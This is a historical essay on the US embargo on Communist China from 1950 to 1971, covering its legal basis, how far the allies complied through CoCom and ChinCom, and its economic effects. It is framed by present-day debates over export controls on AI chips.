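# The US embargo on China, 1950–1971, and its use in debates over AI chips and technological decoupling

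## How the United States imposed the embargo, 1949–1951

The United States embargo on China was a ban on almost all trade with the People's Republic of China, the Communist state that Mao Zedong proclaimed in October 1949. President Harry Truman's administration imposed it in December 1950, during the Korean War, and President Richard Nixon lifted it in 1971. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. People who argue about AI chips cite the embargo because it is the only earlier time that Washington cut off almost all trade with Communist China. In *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* (2026), for instance, the analyst Richard Gray concluded from the embargo that Washington should set more modest aims and expect less of its allies.

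An embargo bans all or nearly all trade with a country. Export controls are narrower and require a government licence only for selling listed goods or technology abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress, governments use sanctions such as embargoes to make the target change its policies, while export controls generally serve to meet a country's own legal and international obligations, though the effect on the target can look the same.

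CoCom, short for Coordinating Committee, was an informal committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, from the middle of 1950, from China. Its members formed it on 22 November 1949, according to Huang, in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s* (2001). It started work in January 1950 and closed in 1994. CoCom never banned all trade with any country. The total ban on trade with China was a US measure, and it went far beyond any list the allies agreed on.

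### The case against severe restrictions

The United States at first planned to allow most trade with Communist China. On 28 February 1949, with Mao's armies close to winning the Chinese civil war, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, completed NSC 41, a paper on trade with China. Truman approved it on 3 March. NSC 41 proposed using trade to keep China from "becoming an adjunct of Soviet power". It argued that China's new rulers would probably fear Soviet economic exploitation and want a wider range of partners. The Soviet presence in Manchuria was already causing tension, and if China went on trading with Japan and the West, the two Communist powers might fall out. The paper therefore recommended controls on only a small class of goods that mattered for security.

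According to Gray, American officials gave four reasons for not imposing stricter controls. Western allies would probably not join in, and American controls could not work without Britain. Heavy pressure might rally the Chinese public behind the new regime and strengthen its control. Strict limits on trade between China and Japan would make Japan, then under American occupation, more dependent on the United States. Officials were most concerned with keeping their flexibility, because a severe policy would leave Washington little to negotiate with and push China towards Moscow.

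The doubt about Britain proved justified within months. British negotiators refused to restrict non-military strategic goods, arguing that such controls would fail, look like sanctions, and endanger Hong Kong and British investments in China. They offered to withhold only goods of "high military value", and only if France, the Netherlands, Belgium, the Philippines and Japan did the same.

The Commerce Department worked from two lists. The I-A list covered goods of direct military use, and officials refused every licence for them. The I-B list covered capital goods with several possible uses, which officials licensed after confirming that a civilian would use them. Exporters could ship everything else to China without applying for a licence.

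Dean Acheson's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation With President Truman* (1949) records that Truman held up a copy of NSC 41 at a cabinet meeting on 16 September and said it was out of date. NSC 48/2, a broader Asia paper that the council adopted on 29 December 1949, still reaffirmed NSC 41's principles. In February 1950, Acheson wrote to the commerce secretary asking for control over every I-B item that Washington already denied or restricted to the Soviet Union (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Commerce*, 1950), but trade in ordinary goods stayed open.

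### From licences to a total ban

The fullest official account of what came next is by David Popper, a State Department official preparing the American position at the United Nations. Popper (1951), in *Position Paper on Economic Measures Against Communist China*, described two rival theories inside the government. One held that trade was "a foot in the door", a way to draw China away from the Kremlin. The other held that the United States should punish China for its hostility and deny it goods that helped the regime. Until March 1950, policy mixed the two, and China got easier terms than the Soviet bloc. After that it got the same terms, a change Popper attributed to the actions of the Chinese regime.

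North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Four days later the State Department told the oil companies Caltex and Stanvac to stop shipping petroleum products, until then classed as non-strategic, to China. On 20 July, Huang writes, the Commerce Department revoked the licences for I-B goods bound for the mainland. That month the allies' Consultative Group in Paris, the senior body above CoCom, also put China under the same prohibited list as the Soviet Union, though Popper thought it acted "somewhat sluggishly".

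All this came before the main Chinese offensive in Korea. In a memorandum of 22 November, *United States Policy Toward Trade With China*, Jessup (1950) already called the current policy one of "virtual embargo". It was only "virtual" because goods outside the strategic lists could still leave under a general licence, a standing permission that spared exporters from applying case by case. That left open a large trade in raw cotton, more than three-quarters of which China bought from the United States.

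After Chinese forces attacked in strength in late November, the Truman administration closed the remaining gaps in its trade controls within about two weeks. On 3 December the Commerce Department withdrew the general licence and began requiring a separate, validated licence for any commodity going to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. (Popper dates the first of the December measures to the 2nd, but Acheson and Huang both date this rule to the 3rd, and the Otago Daily Times' *Japanese Order* (1950), printed that week, dates it to Sunday, which was the 3rd.) On 8 December the department barred American ships and planes from carrying any goods to China, even between two foreign ports, as the news report *America Bans Shipment Of Strategic Materials To Communist Countries* described. At midnight on 16 December the Treasury froze Chinese assets within American jurisdiction, and the government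 forbade American ships to call at Chinese Communist ports.

Washington introduced these restrictions rather quietly. Acheson (1950), in *The Secretary of State to All Diplomatic Offices*, told American missions abroad to "play down these steps", because other governments might read them as a move towards full war with China. He added that the United States did not want the restrictions to become permanent. Even the export ban was formally a licensing rule, applied through ordinary export controls. A progress report of 21 December recorded that officials were approving no applications for China, and that the State Department had asked Commerce not to announce that it would refuse them all.

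Popper gave three grounds for dropping the "foot in the door". Losing American cotton would hurt China's textile industry, the largest productive part of its modern industrial economy. Medicines and chemicals would reach the army before civilians. Continuing to trade as usual would earn Beijing's contempt and bring no political return. But four months on, he saw limited effect on Beijing's policy or on the fighting power of its armies in Korea, and he expected China to find other sources in time for most of its imports except cotton. NSC 41 had raised a similar objection about allied support. The war had changed what Washington wanted from trade policy, but it had not made the allies more willing to restrict trade.

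### The two legal halves

Two departments ran the embargo under two laws. The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Act of 1949, which let the president prohibit or license exports of goods from the United States, whoever the buyer was. The act did not cover imports from China or Chinese money in American banks.

To freeze Chinese assets, the administration used the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war against Germany. Section 5(b) let the president regulate or prohibit financial and property dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. In 1933 Congress extended this power from wartime to any national emergency the president declared, and Franklin Roosevelt later used it to freeze the assets of German-occupied Europe and Japan before the United States was at war with Germany or Japan. Truman never asked Congress to declare war on China,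 so he needed a national emergency to use the power. He declared one on 16 December 1950, the day of the freeze. The Federal Register's *Proclaiming the Existence of a National Emergency* (1950) cites "recent events in Korea and elsewhere" and the threat of "communist imperialism" as grounds.

The Treasury's rules under this power, the Foreign Assets Control Regulations, were very broad. Their later codified text prohibits listed transactions without a Treasury license if they are by or on behalf of a designated country or its nationals, or if they involve property in which that country or its nationals have had any interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". A separate section covers imports. To enforce it, the Treasury came to treat whole classes of merchandise as "Chinese-type goods", so Indian lychee nuts and Japanese soy sauce needed a certificate showing that they had not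 come from China. The rules also applied to firms abroad that Americans owned or controlled. The National Security Council later considered exceptions for these firms after friction with friendly governments.

A hypothetical deal shows why Washington wanted both parts of the embargo. Suppose a Shanghai cotton mill orders $100,000 of raw cotton from a Houston merchant in January 1951. The mill will pay half from its account at a New York bank and half in hog bristles, which American firms use in brushes.

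Under the Commerce rule alone, the merchant applies for a licence, Commerce refuses it, and the cotton stays in Texas. But the mill can still tell its New York bank to pay a cotton dealer in Karachi, and it can sell its bristles to a brushmaker in New York and spend the proceeds in Karachi. Commerce has nothing to license because no goods leave the United States. The Treasury rules block both transactions, because the bank account belongs to a Chinese national and the bristles are a Chinese import.

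The Treasury rules alone would block the original sale, because the buyer is Chinese. Suppose instead that a British trader in Hong Kong buys the cotton with his own money, hoping to resell it wherever the price is best. No Chinese party has any interest in that sale, so the Treasury has no ground to forbid it. Once the bales reach Hong Kong, the trader can offer them to Shanghai. The Commerce rule can prevent this because every export to Hong Kong needs a licence, and an official can refuse a quantity larger than the colony could use without having to prove who the final buyer will be.

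China's leaders saw the first of these gaps at once. On 15 December 1950, a day before the freeze, the CCP Central Committee circulated a report on how to respond, the *Report of the Central Financial and Economic Commission on U.S. Economic Blockade* (1950). According to the report, China had about $120–130 million of foreign purchase orders outstanding, roughly half of them in dollars, but only about $18 million of direct orders from the United States and Japan. The commission had heard, without details, that American banks were refusing dollar payments for Chinese orders in Europe. Still, it judged that Washington so far controlled only exports and had not formally frozen foreign exchange, though it thought a freeze likely. It planned to cancel the American and Japanese orders and spend the money elsewhere. Fearing a freeze, it had been buying heavily since July, placing about $200 million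 of orders, of which around half had arrived. The export rule alone threatened a small part of China's foreign buying, but the freeze also put its dollars at risk.

The December rule required licences for exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, but officials did grant them for Hong Kong. It therefore faced unusually broad export controls rather than an embargo. "We have no desire to strangle Hongkong," a Commerce spokesman said on 19 December, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S.A. Will Permit Certain Shipments To Hongkong* (1950) reported. The National Security Council's *United States Export Licensing Policy Toward Hong Kong and Macao* later limited licences to goods that met essential short-term needs for local consumption and goods that Hong Kong would resell outside the Soviet bloc.

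### What the United Nations recommended

In 1951, American export policy was less strict toward the Soviet Union than toward China. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policies and Programs in the Economic Field*, known as NSC 104/2, continued the ban on all exports to Communist China, Manchuria and North Korea. For the Soviet Union and its European satellites, it kept a licensing system, with an outright ban on the most sensitive goods. It also directed American diplomats to press as many friendly countries as possible, at the United Nations and elsewhere, for controls on China. Lay (1951), the council's executive secretary, circulated the paper, and Truman approved it on 12 April.

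The United States did not ask the UN to adopt its own total ban. Britain strongly opposed a full embargo because it doubted that China depended much on imports by sea and feared retaliation, and it expected India, Burma and Pakistan to stay out. Popper concluded that getting many countries to sign mattered more than banning many goods, since the main value of UN action might be to condemn China publicly. He also advised using a general formula and letting each government decide what it covered, because naming specific commodities tended to start long arguments. Such a loose formula had a further advantage for Washington, since it would lend "a certain United Nations sanction" to the total American ban.

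The General Assembly adopted Resolution 500 (V) on 18 May 1951 by 47 votes to none, with 8 abstentions and 5 members present but not voting. The Nationalist government on Taiwan, which still held China's seat, voted in favour. The resolution recommended that every state embargo shipments to Communist China and North Korea of arms, ammunition and implements of war, atomic energy materials, petroleum, transport materials of strategic value, and items useful in making arms. According to Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, each state was to decide which of its exports fell under those headings and to co-operate with the others.

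The resolution changed little for Canada and the main Western European traders, which had been confidentially withholding petroleum, munitions and an agreed list of the most strategic materials since the previous summer. It gave such controls a public basis and invited the rest of the UN to adopt them. It was also far narrower than the American embargo in other respects. It covered exports to China but not imports from China, and it did not freeze any funds. As an Assembly recommendation, it was not binding. A government could comply fully and still let its merchants sell medicines or woollen cloth to Shanghai and buy Chinese silk with the proceeds.

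## How far the allies complied, 1951–1970

Resolution 500 left each government free to decide what to withhold from China, so the United States used its aid to put pressure on its allies. In October 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. The act required countries that wanted American aid to embargo strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and to other nations that threatened American security. A country that shipped them arms or atomic materials lost its aid automatically. For other goods, the president could continue the aid if cutting it off would harm American security. This exception mattered because the United States needed the British and French armies at least as much as it wanted the two countries' help against China.

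American officials also wanted a separate "Far East" organisation to run the controls on China, but Canada, France and Britain opposed it in August 1952. As Gray describes, the two sides settled on a China Committee, or ChinCom, under CoCom, and Japan joined both bodies in September. Both had the same fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven European countries. According to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023), CoCom required unanimity to authorise an export, which gave each member a veto. But both bodies were informal, so a government could stop co-operating without breaking any law.

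### What the differential covered

CoCom kept three lists for the Soviet bloc. Members embargoed everything on List I, sold List II goods in limited quantities, and monitored and reported sales of List III goods. For China, they agreed to embargo all three lists. They also embargoed a China Special List, proposed by Britain, of additional machine tools, iron and steel products and power equipment. These extra restrictions, known as the China differential, stopped a British firm from selling Shanghai a List II machine that it could sell to Moscow within a quota.

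The differential grew whenever CoCom eased the Soviet lists, so no single count of items describes it for long. In August 1954 CoCom cut the number of entries on its three lists by 37, 77 and 40 per cent, while ChinCom neither eased the Chinese controls nor added to them. In the State Department memorandum *CFEP Review of Economic Defense Policy*, Kalijarvi (1957) attributed a large increase in the differential to these cuts.

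Nearly all the allies also kept buying from China. Of the fifteen members, only Greece joined the United States in banning Chinese imports, according to the CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* (1955), a joint estimate by several American intelligence agencies.

### Japan and Ceylon

Of the allies, Japan had the most to lose from the embargo. In 1936 mainland China, including Manchuria, took 18 per cent of Japan's exports and supplied 11 per cent of its imports, and by 1939 it was Japan's most important trading area. China also supplied almost all of Japan's imported coking coal. This trade was somewhat larger than it would otherwise have been, because Japan had seized Manchuria and ran it partly as a protected market.

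When the American occupation ended in April 1952, Japan still banned all exports to China. In *Japanese Export Controls on Trade With China*, Linder reported to the acting secretary of state that the Defense Department wanted to keep the ban, even for non-strategic goods. Defense got much of what it wanted when the Japanese representative in Washington, under what Gray calls "intense pressure" from Defense Secretary Robert Lovett, conceded that Japan would follow American embargo lists, including future ones. The two governments initialled an understanding on 5 September 1952. Japan thus entered ChinCom having privately promised to be stricter than ChinCom required. Its exports to China fell from about $20 million in 1950 to $0.6 million in 1952.

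American officials soon began to loosen this arrangement. In March 1954 the NSC Planning Board's *United States and Free World Controls Over Transactions with Communist China* set out two proposals. State, Defense and the foreign aid agency wanted to ease Japan's controls gradually to the ChinCom level, while Commerce wanted to do it at once. Japanese exports to China recovered to an estimated $18 million that year, only 1.1 per cent of Japan's total exports. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), China also held back coal and iron ore to push Japan into dropping the ChinCom controls.

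Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, belonged to neither ChinCom nor the United Nations. It needed rice, and in 1952 it agreed to trade rubber for rice with China. The United States withheld aid in response. China's recorded rubber imports fell from $110 million in 1951 to $23 million in 1952, then recovered to $54 million in 1953. Ceylon's total recorded sales to China were $23 million in 1952 and $55 million in 1953, so nearly all of the rubber in those years must have been Ceylonese. China was willing to pay extra for it. The CIA thought China chose more expensive suppliers outside ChinCom partly to put pressure on ChinCom members.

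The aid penalty was short-lived and did not stop the trade. By August 1957 American policy was to warn Ceylon that Washington would reconsider economic aid if Ceylon *expanded* its sales of rubber or strategic goods to the Communist bloc. Until then, American diplomats had also been instructed to urge Ceylon to stop selling rubber to China. The National Security Council softened this to asking Ceylon to "minimize" such exports, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services.

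### The argument after the armistice

The Korean armistice of July 1953 removed the reason that most allies had accepted for treating China worse than the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower had expected this, and in June he asked for every diplomatic effort to keep the allies complying until there was a political settlement. According to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Americans were to tell the allies that trade controls had been one of the main reasons why China sought an armistice. This was a strong claim, since Popper had seen little effect on the fighting two years earlier, although the allies had tightened their controls since.

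The CIA summarised the allies' case in January 1955. The allies argued that, with the fighting over in Korea and Indochina, China should be treated the same as the rest of the bloc. They said peaceful trade would lower the risk of war and make China less dependent on Moscow. They also argued that the differential mostly hurt Hong Kong and Japan, since China could buy through Eastern Europe. The argument was also made publicly in Britain, where the historian and economist G. D. H. Cole set out what the New Statesman called the "material and moral" case for defying American pressure in his article *Trade with China* (1954).

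The claim about Eastern Europe proved correct. A Western European exporter would declare a permitted destination for a cargo of steel, and after it left, a trader would have it reloaded for China, usually at the Polish port of Gdynia. The CIA estimated that $65 million of goods reached China by such diversions in 1953, including about $50 million of iron and steel. Another $28 million arrived unrecorded through Macao, Hong Kong and elsewhere. Together these equalled about a third of China's recorded imports from non-Communist countries. The 1954 cuts to the Soviet lists made diversion easier, because Eastern European countries could now openly buy more of the goods that China wanted.

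American officials disagreed, or changed their minds, about why the allies objected to the embargo. In July 1955 Kalijarvi, in *Transmittal to the Dodge Council of Draft Report on Economic Defense Policy*, reported that their objections were primarily political, except in Japan's case. This fits the trade figures, since China mattered little to anyone's trade except Ceylon's and Hong Kong's. By 1957, though, the CIA attributed the allied pressure largely to trading interests. Britain had both political and commercial reasons, since it recognised the People's Republic, governed Hong Kong and had a large stake in shipping to China. In 1953, 85 per cent of the ships calling at Chinese ports flew non-Communist flags, and 60 per cent of those were British.

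### How Britain ended the differential

By early December 1955, Britain had decided to reduce its controls on trade with China on its own, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked British Foreign Secretary Harold Macmillan to wait "until we can talk it over". Macmillan agreed to take no effective action before a planned visit to Washington.

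Instead, the allies made more use of a loophole that let ChinCom members sell embargoed goods as exceptions. For most goods on the three CoCom lists, a government had to consult the others beforehand and show that it was getting something adequate in return. For the China Special List and a few List III items, it only had to notify them afterwards. Governments relied on this easier procedure in the second half of 1956. Exceptions rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and $79 million in 1956. Britain's position was that the goods would not add to Communist war potential, according to The Press (1957) of New Zealand.

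By the spring of 1957 the British government was also under pressure at home. In April, Caccia told the State Department in *Letter From the British Ambassador* that over 100 members of Parliament from both sides of the House had backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports. The Federation of British Industries had also appealed to the government.

ChinCom took up the question on 7 May. France proposed ending the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items if the allies tightened controls on the rest. On 21 May a small group of delegations proposed a compromise, which the United States and most members supported. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

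On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Goods embargoed for both would stay embargoed, while those embargoed only for China would move to the quota list or the watch list, or become free to sell. Asked about the other member countries, Lloyd said they had been waiting to hear from Britain and most would probably follow (Hansard, 1957). One MP congratulated him on a "belated if partial return to common sense".

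Eisenhower put up little resistance. According to a note to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957), he told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential, although he did not advocate ending it completely.

### Were the Joint Chiefs right?

The Joint Chiefs were much less relaxed. In a memorandum sent on 13 June, which Gray quotes, they argued that the differential served "to retard [China's] industrial growth" and its ability to turn that growth into military action. They also feared that more trade with China would bring Communist influence into Japan. Gray rightly reads the memorandum as a clear departure from the thinking before the Korean War, but that departure was already several years old. In March 1954, the NSC Planning Board had proposed using economic restrictions to put "difficulties and delays" in the way of Chinese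 industrialisation.

Judging whether the differential did this requires separating its effects from those of the American embargo. The CIA estimated in 1955 that Western controls of all kinds had cost China roughly $200 million in 1953, a serious loss that could have paid for about half again as many capital goods imports. But relaxing allied controls to the Soviet level would give China no commodity that it could not already get by transshipment. The controls cost China foreign exchange, mostly through measures that only Washington could lift.

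| What China would gain from | Who had to act | CIA estimate, 1955 ($ million a year) | CIA estimate, 1957 ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct shipping and normal prices for controlled goods | ChinCom members | 40–50 | 35 |
| Western tankers carrying refined petroleum | ChinCom members | Not listed separately | Up to 30 |
| More exports to Japan | China, once Japan eased its controls | 35–50 | Up to 50 |
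| Exports to the United States | United States | 60–80 | 50 |
| Remittances from Chinese overseas | United States | 30–50 | 25 |
| Total | | 165–230 | Up to 190 |

The Joint Chiefs had a point about industry, but it applied mostly to the American embargo, which nobody was proposing to end. The amount most directly at stake in May 1957 was $35 million a year, or about 9 per cent of China's recorded imports from non-Communist countries in 1956. Their claim about the military is weaker, because the CIA had found that trade controls had little effect on China's military build-up. Beijing gave the build-up priority, and the Soviet Union supplied the heavy equipment.

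In 1954 State, Defense and the aid agency made another argument for strictness. They conceded that they saw no compelling economic case for or against relaxing America's own controls, but they wanted to keep the full embargo because they believed any American relaxation would encourage the allies to relax further. On this view, the embargo helped preserve the differential. The United States kept the embargo even though no differential remained after 1957.

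The National Security Council (1957) discussed this in September. Clarence Randall, who chaired the government's Council on Foreign Economic Policy, reported that the multilateral controls on China had disappeared and that rebuilding them through bilateral talks was largely "a pious hope". He personally thought the American embargo made very little sense because it penalised American firms and handed China's trade to the Soviet bloc. Dulles answered that lifting it would shake the weaker non-Communist governments of Asia. The council kept the embargo. It also decided not to sanction allies for dropping the differential, although the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, worried that the United States was partly paying for the goods they shipped to China. Huang writes that some American businesses asked for a review of the embargo after the allies relaxed their controls, but that their requests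 changed nothing.

### Allied trade before and after 1957

Allied sales to China were climbing well before Lloyd announced that Britain would drop the differential, which was already failing in practice. ChinCom countries' recorded exports to China rose from $80 million in 1954 to $110 million in 1955 and $202 million in 1956. Their recorded imports from China rose from $113 million in 1954 to $208 million in 1956. The value of exceptions grew by $69 million in 1956 while allied exports grew by $92 million, so exceptions may account for up to three-quarters of that year's increase.

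What happened afterwards is harder to credit to its removal. Japan's trade did not simply take off. Its prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, angered Beijing by visiting Taiwan in June 1957, and after someone trampled a Chinese flag at an exhibition in Nagasaki the two countries' trade relations broke down. Trade regained its earlier level only in 1963. By 1965 it had reached $454 million, Gray reports, against about $60 million in the CIA's figures for 1954. (Gray starts the comparison from $4.4 million in 1952, which is too low: the CIA has Japan importing $15 million from China that year.)

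Gray reports that British trade with China rose from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970. The later figure is hard to believe because it would equal about a quarter of China's entire foreign trade in 1959, the peak year before the collapse of the early 1960s. British trade with China certainly continued under the looser rules, but the 1970 figure is a poor measure of its growth.

### American-owned firms abroad

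After the differential ended, Treasury regulations still bound American-owned firms in allied countries, including a great many in Canada. Corcoran explains in *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, a study in the McGill Law Journal, that Canada allowed trade with China in anything outside the CoCom list, but a Canadian company with an American parent could not sell China anything without American permission. In the best-known case, a Canadian subsidiary lost the chance to sell China 1,000 motor vehicles. In 1958 Washington began to make exceptions for such firms, but it did not give up its claim to control them.

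The Treasury's reach was limited in practice. As far as Corcoran could tell, the United States had never tried to enforce the rules directly against a foreign subsidiary. It took action against the American shareholders, who were within its jurisdiction, and relied on them to order the subsidiaries to comply.

In 1965 a French court found a way round US control over American-owned subsidiaries' trade with China. Fruehauf-France, which a Detroit company controlled, had contracted in late 1964 to supply the French truck maker Berliet with trailers bound for China. The US Treasury told the American parent to stop the deal, and the parent told its subsidiary to do so. The French directors, a minority on the board, went to court, arguing that breaking the contract would expose the firm to ruinous damages. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract,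 which left the American parent with little power to stop it. The Paris appeal court upheld the decision, citing the jobs of more than 600 workers.

This remedy required local directors willing to sue and a judge willing to displace the owners, so it did not help every subsidiary. Broader relief came on 24 December 1969, when the Treasury licensed most business with China by firms abroad. The licence still excluded "merchandise of U.S. origin", and the Treasury did not say how much American content made a product American. Corcoran immediately saw that this was a problem for Canada, where nearly every car built by an American-owned plant since the 1965 automotive agreement with the United States probably contained some American parts. A new order for 1,000 vehicles might therefore have failed again.

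## What the embargo did to China, and how Nixon ended it

China changed its main trading partners twice while the American embargo was in force. Countries outside the Communist bloc accounted for 71 per cent of its trade in 1950 but only 26 per cent in 1954, according to a 1966 CIA report that Gray cites. By 1967 their share had recovered to 75 per cent, according to the CIA's May 1968 memorandum *Communist China*. The Soviet share rose and then collapsed. It was 54.8 per cent in 1952 and 1.03 per cent in 1970, according to Chinese estimates that Gray takes from the historian Shu Guang Zhang's *Economic Cold War* (2002). The American embargo cannot explain both swings, since it hardly changed between 1950 and 1969.

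The fall in the Western share also makes the loss of Western trade look larger than it was. A 1954 article reprinted in the New Statesman (2026) put China's total trade at $1.2 billion in 1950 and roughly $3 billion in 1953, with the Eastern bloc's share growing from a quarter to three-quarters. On those figures, China's trade with the bloc grew from $300 million to $2.25 billion, while its trade with everyone else fell only from about $900 million to $750 million. These sums are rough because China's official rates for the rouble and the dollar did not match the international rate between the two currencies, as Hok points out in *The Foreign Trade of Communist China*. Unrecorded imports of Western goods, which the CIA put at $50–76 million a year in 1954–56, add to the uncertainty.

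Western sales to China dropped with the allied controls rather than the American ban. China's imports from non-Communist countries peaked in the first half of 1951, after Washington had stopped its exports, and fell sharply in the second half as other governments tightened their rules, according to the State Department's *OIR Contribution to SE 37* (1953). Part of that peak probably came from purchases China had rushed through for fear of a freeze. Exports to China from Britain and Hong Kong fell from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952, though their imports from China held fairly steady.

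The embargo did deprive China of a large customer. The United States took almost $150 million of Chinese goods in 1950, about a quarter of China's exports, according to the CIA's *US-China Trade Potential* (1970). Holliday and Hardt (1981), in *China-U.S. Trade*, put two-way trade that year at $191 million and call it 22.5 per cent of China's total. But $191 million is only 16 per cent of China's total trade of $1.2 billion. The 22.5 per cent figure fits China's trade with non-Communist countries alone.

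### What the Soviet Union supplied

During China's first five-year plan, from 1953 to 1957, the Soviet Union supported 166 industrial enterprises and made ten loan payments totalling 1.274 billion roubles, Gray writes. The core of this programme was a group of large steel, power, machinery and arms plants usually called the 156 Projects. The Soviet Union thus supplied much of the heavy equipment that ChinCom members were withholding.

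Soviet aid was limited and came with conditions. Stalin urged China to lower its planned growth from 20 to 15 per cent because he worried about the burden on the Soviet economy. Moscow expected China to pay for Soviet goods in US dollars and to meet export quotas for rubber and important minerals. It also delayed military equipment and refused to help with an aluminium factory in Guizhou. The embargo made it harder for China to earn those dollars, since it could no longer sell to Americans, and the allied controls made rubber more expensive. In October 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai told a government meeting that China would keep seeking Soviet aid but should "get rid of the illusion of relying [on them]".

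On 16 July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew all its advisers and technicians. China's total trade fell from $4.3 billion in 1959 to $2.7 billion in 1962. The Soviet withdrawal was one cause. Another was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, which had collapsed into famine and left China needing grain. According to a NATO paper, Chinese exports from 1957 to 1972 followed the country's own economic cycles, even though world trade grew almost without a break.

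China then turned to the West for grain, fertiliser and modern equipment. It could do so because most allies had dropped the China differential three years earlier. Canada and Australia became its main wheat suppliers.

### Putting a price on the controls

The most cited estimate of the damage comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), a study of 174 cases. It puts the combined cost to China of the American embargo and the ChinCom controls at $106 million a year, which was 0.5 per cent of China's gross national product (GNP), or $0.20 a head.

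To reach such figures, Hufbauer and colleagues first estimate how much trade, aid or credit the target initially lost per year. They multiply this by a coefficient for how much the loss hurt, since a country that loses one supplier can often find another. Then they subtract any help the target received because of the sanctions. During the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935–36, for example, Italy's exports fell by $56 million and its imports by $72 million over six months. They doubled both to get yearly sums and took 30 per cent of each, which gave $34 million and $43 million. They then added $9 million for forced gold sales, for a total of $86 million.

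The weakness is the coefficient, which they acknowledge setting by their own judgment. If they had chosen 60 per cent for Italy, the cost would have been $163 million. The book also lists the China case twice, once for three years of the Korean War and once for the full 21 years, and gives the same $106 million both times, although the allied controls were far tighter in 1952 than in 1965. Even the CIA's higher estimate for 1953, about $200 million, would be slightly under 1 per cent of the GNP that the book's figures imply. The direct cost was therefore small relative to the Chinese economy, but not relative to China's capacity to buy machinery abroad.

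Hufbauer and colleagues also score each case from 1 to 16. They grade the result and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, then multiply the two grades. A score of 9 or more counts as a success.

| Case | Cost a year ($ million) | Share of target's GNP | Result × contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and ChinCom against China, 1949–70 | 106 | 0.5% | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Soviet Union against China, 1960–70 | 287 | 0.5% | 2 × 2 | 4 |
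| United States and CoCom against the Soviet bloc, 1948–94 | 706 | 0.2% | 3 × 2 | 6 |

The CoCom controls on the Soviet bloc score highest, although they cost their target the smallest share of its GNP. They covered only listed goods, so the comparison does not support the idea that a wider ban works better. But the comparison is a weak test, because the three cases are very different and the grades are matters of judgment.

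The equal percentages for the American and Soviet measures are also questionable. Soviet engineers left in the middle of projects that Chinese staff could not yet run alone, and an estimate of lost trade and aid is a poor measure of that disruption.

The score also depends on the goals the book assigns to the countries imposing the sanctions. For the China case, those goals were to retaliate, first for the Communist takeover and then for China's help to North Korea, and to weaken China's military potential. Splitting China from the Soviet Union was not one of them, so the end of that alliance could not raise the score.

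### Did the embargo break the Sino-Soviet alliance?

Zhang argues that sanctions may have little or no immediate effect but large indirect and long-term ones. In his account, China had little access to Western goods, so it pressed the Soviet Union for much more aid than Soviet leaders thought feasible, and the resulting quarrels helped end the alliance between the two countries. He also argues that the sanctions partly prompted the Anti-Rightist campaign of 1957, in which the Communist Party punished hundreds of thousands of supposed critics, and the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958 and ended in a famine that killed tens of millions.

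NSC 41 warned that harsh restrictions would push China towards Moscow. Zhang's view is compatible with that warning, because he argues that China's dependence on Moscow later caused the trouble between them. The quarrels over loans, quotas and refused projects support this view.

But China would have depended on Moscow to some extent anyway. Mao announced that China would "lean to one side" in mid-1949, well before the embargo. China and the Soviet Union also had serious quarrels that had little to do with trade. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin, which alarmed Mao. Khrushchev then sought better relations with Washington, and in 1959 he went back on a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb. The embargo probably made the disputes over aid worse, but it is hard to argue that the alliance would have survived without it.

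The argument about the Great Leap is weaker because Mao launched the Leap after most allies had dropped the differential, when China had better access to Western goods than at any time since 1951. Zhang could answer that years of isolation had already convinced Mao that China must rely on itself. That may be true, but there were also strong domestic causes. The Anti-Rightist campaign followed a wave of criticism that Mao had invited, and many Chinese leaders were impatient with slow, Soviet-style planning.

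### Did it slow or spur Chinese technology?

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, while the American embargo was fully in force. The bomb programme had begun with Soviet help, including equipment for enriching uranium, and Chinese scientists finished the work after Moscow withdrew its support. China's early computers also began with Soviet designs. The first, completed in 1958, followed the M-3, and a larger machine of 1959 followed the BESM. In both fields, Chinese engineers learned from a foreign supplier before they had to work without one. The bomb test is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim, common in arguments about chips today, that controls spur self-reliance.

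The economists Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li tested the value of Soviet help in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2021). Because of delays, some of the 156 Projects were unfinished when the alliance broke down, and China completed them with its own technology. Giorcelli and Li compared these plants with those the Soviet Union had equipped in time. Plants that received both Soviet machinery and know-how performed better for decades, while the benefit of machinery alone soon faded. The study concerns the Soviet cutoff, not the American embargo, but it is evidence against the view that losing foreign expertise was good for Chinese industry.

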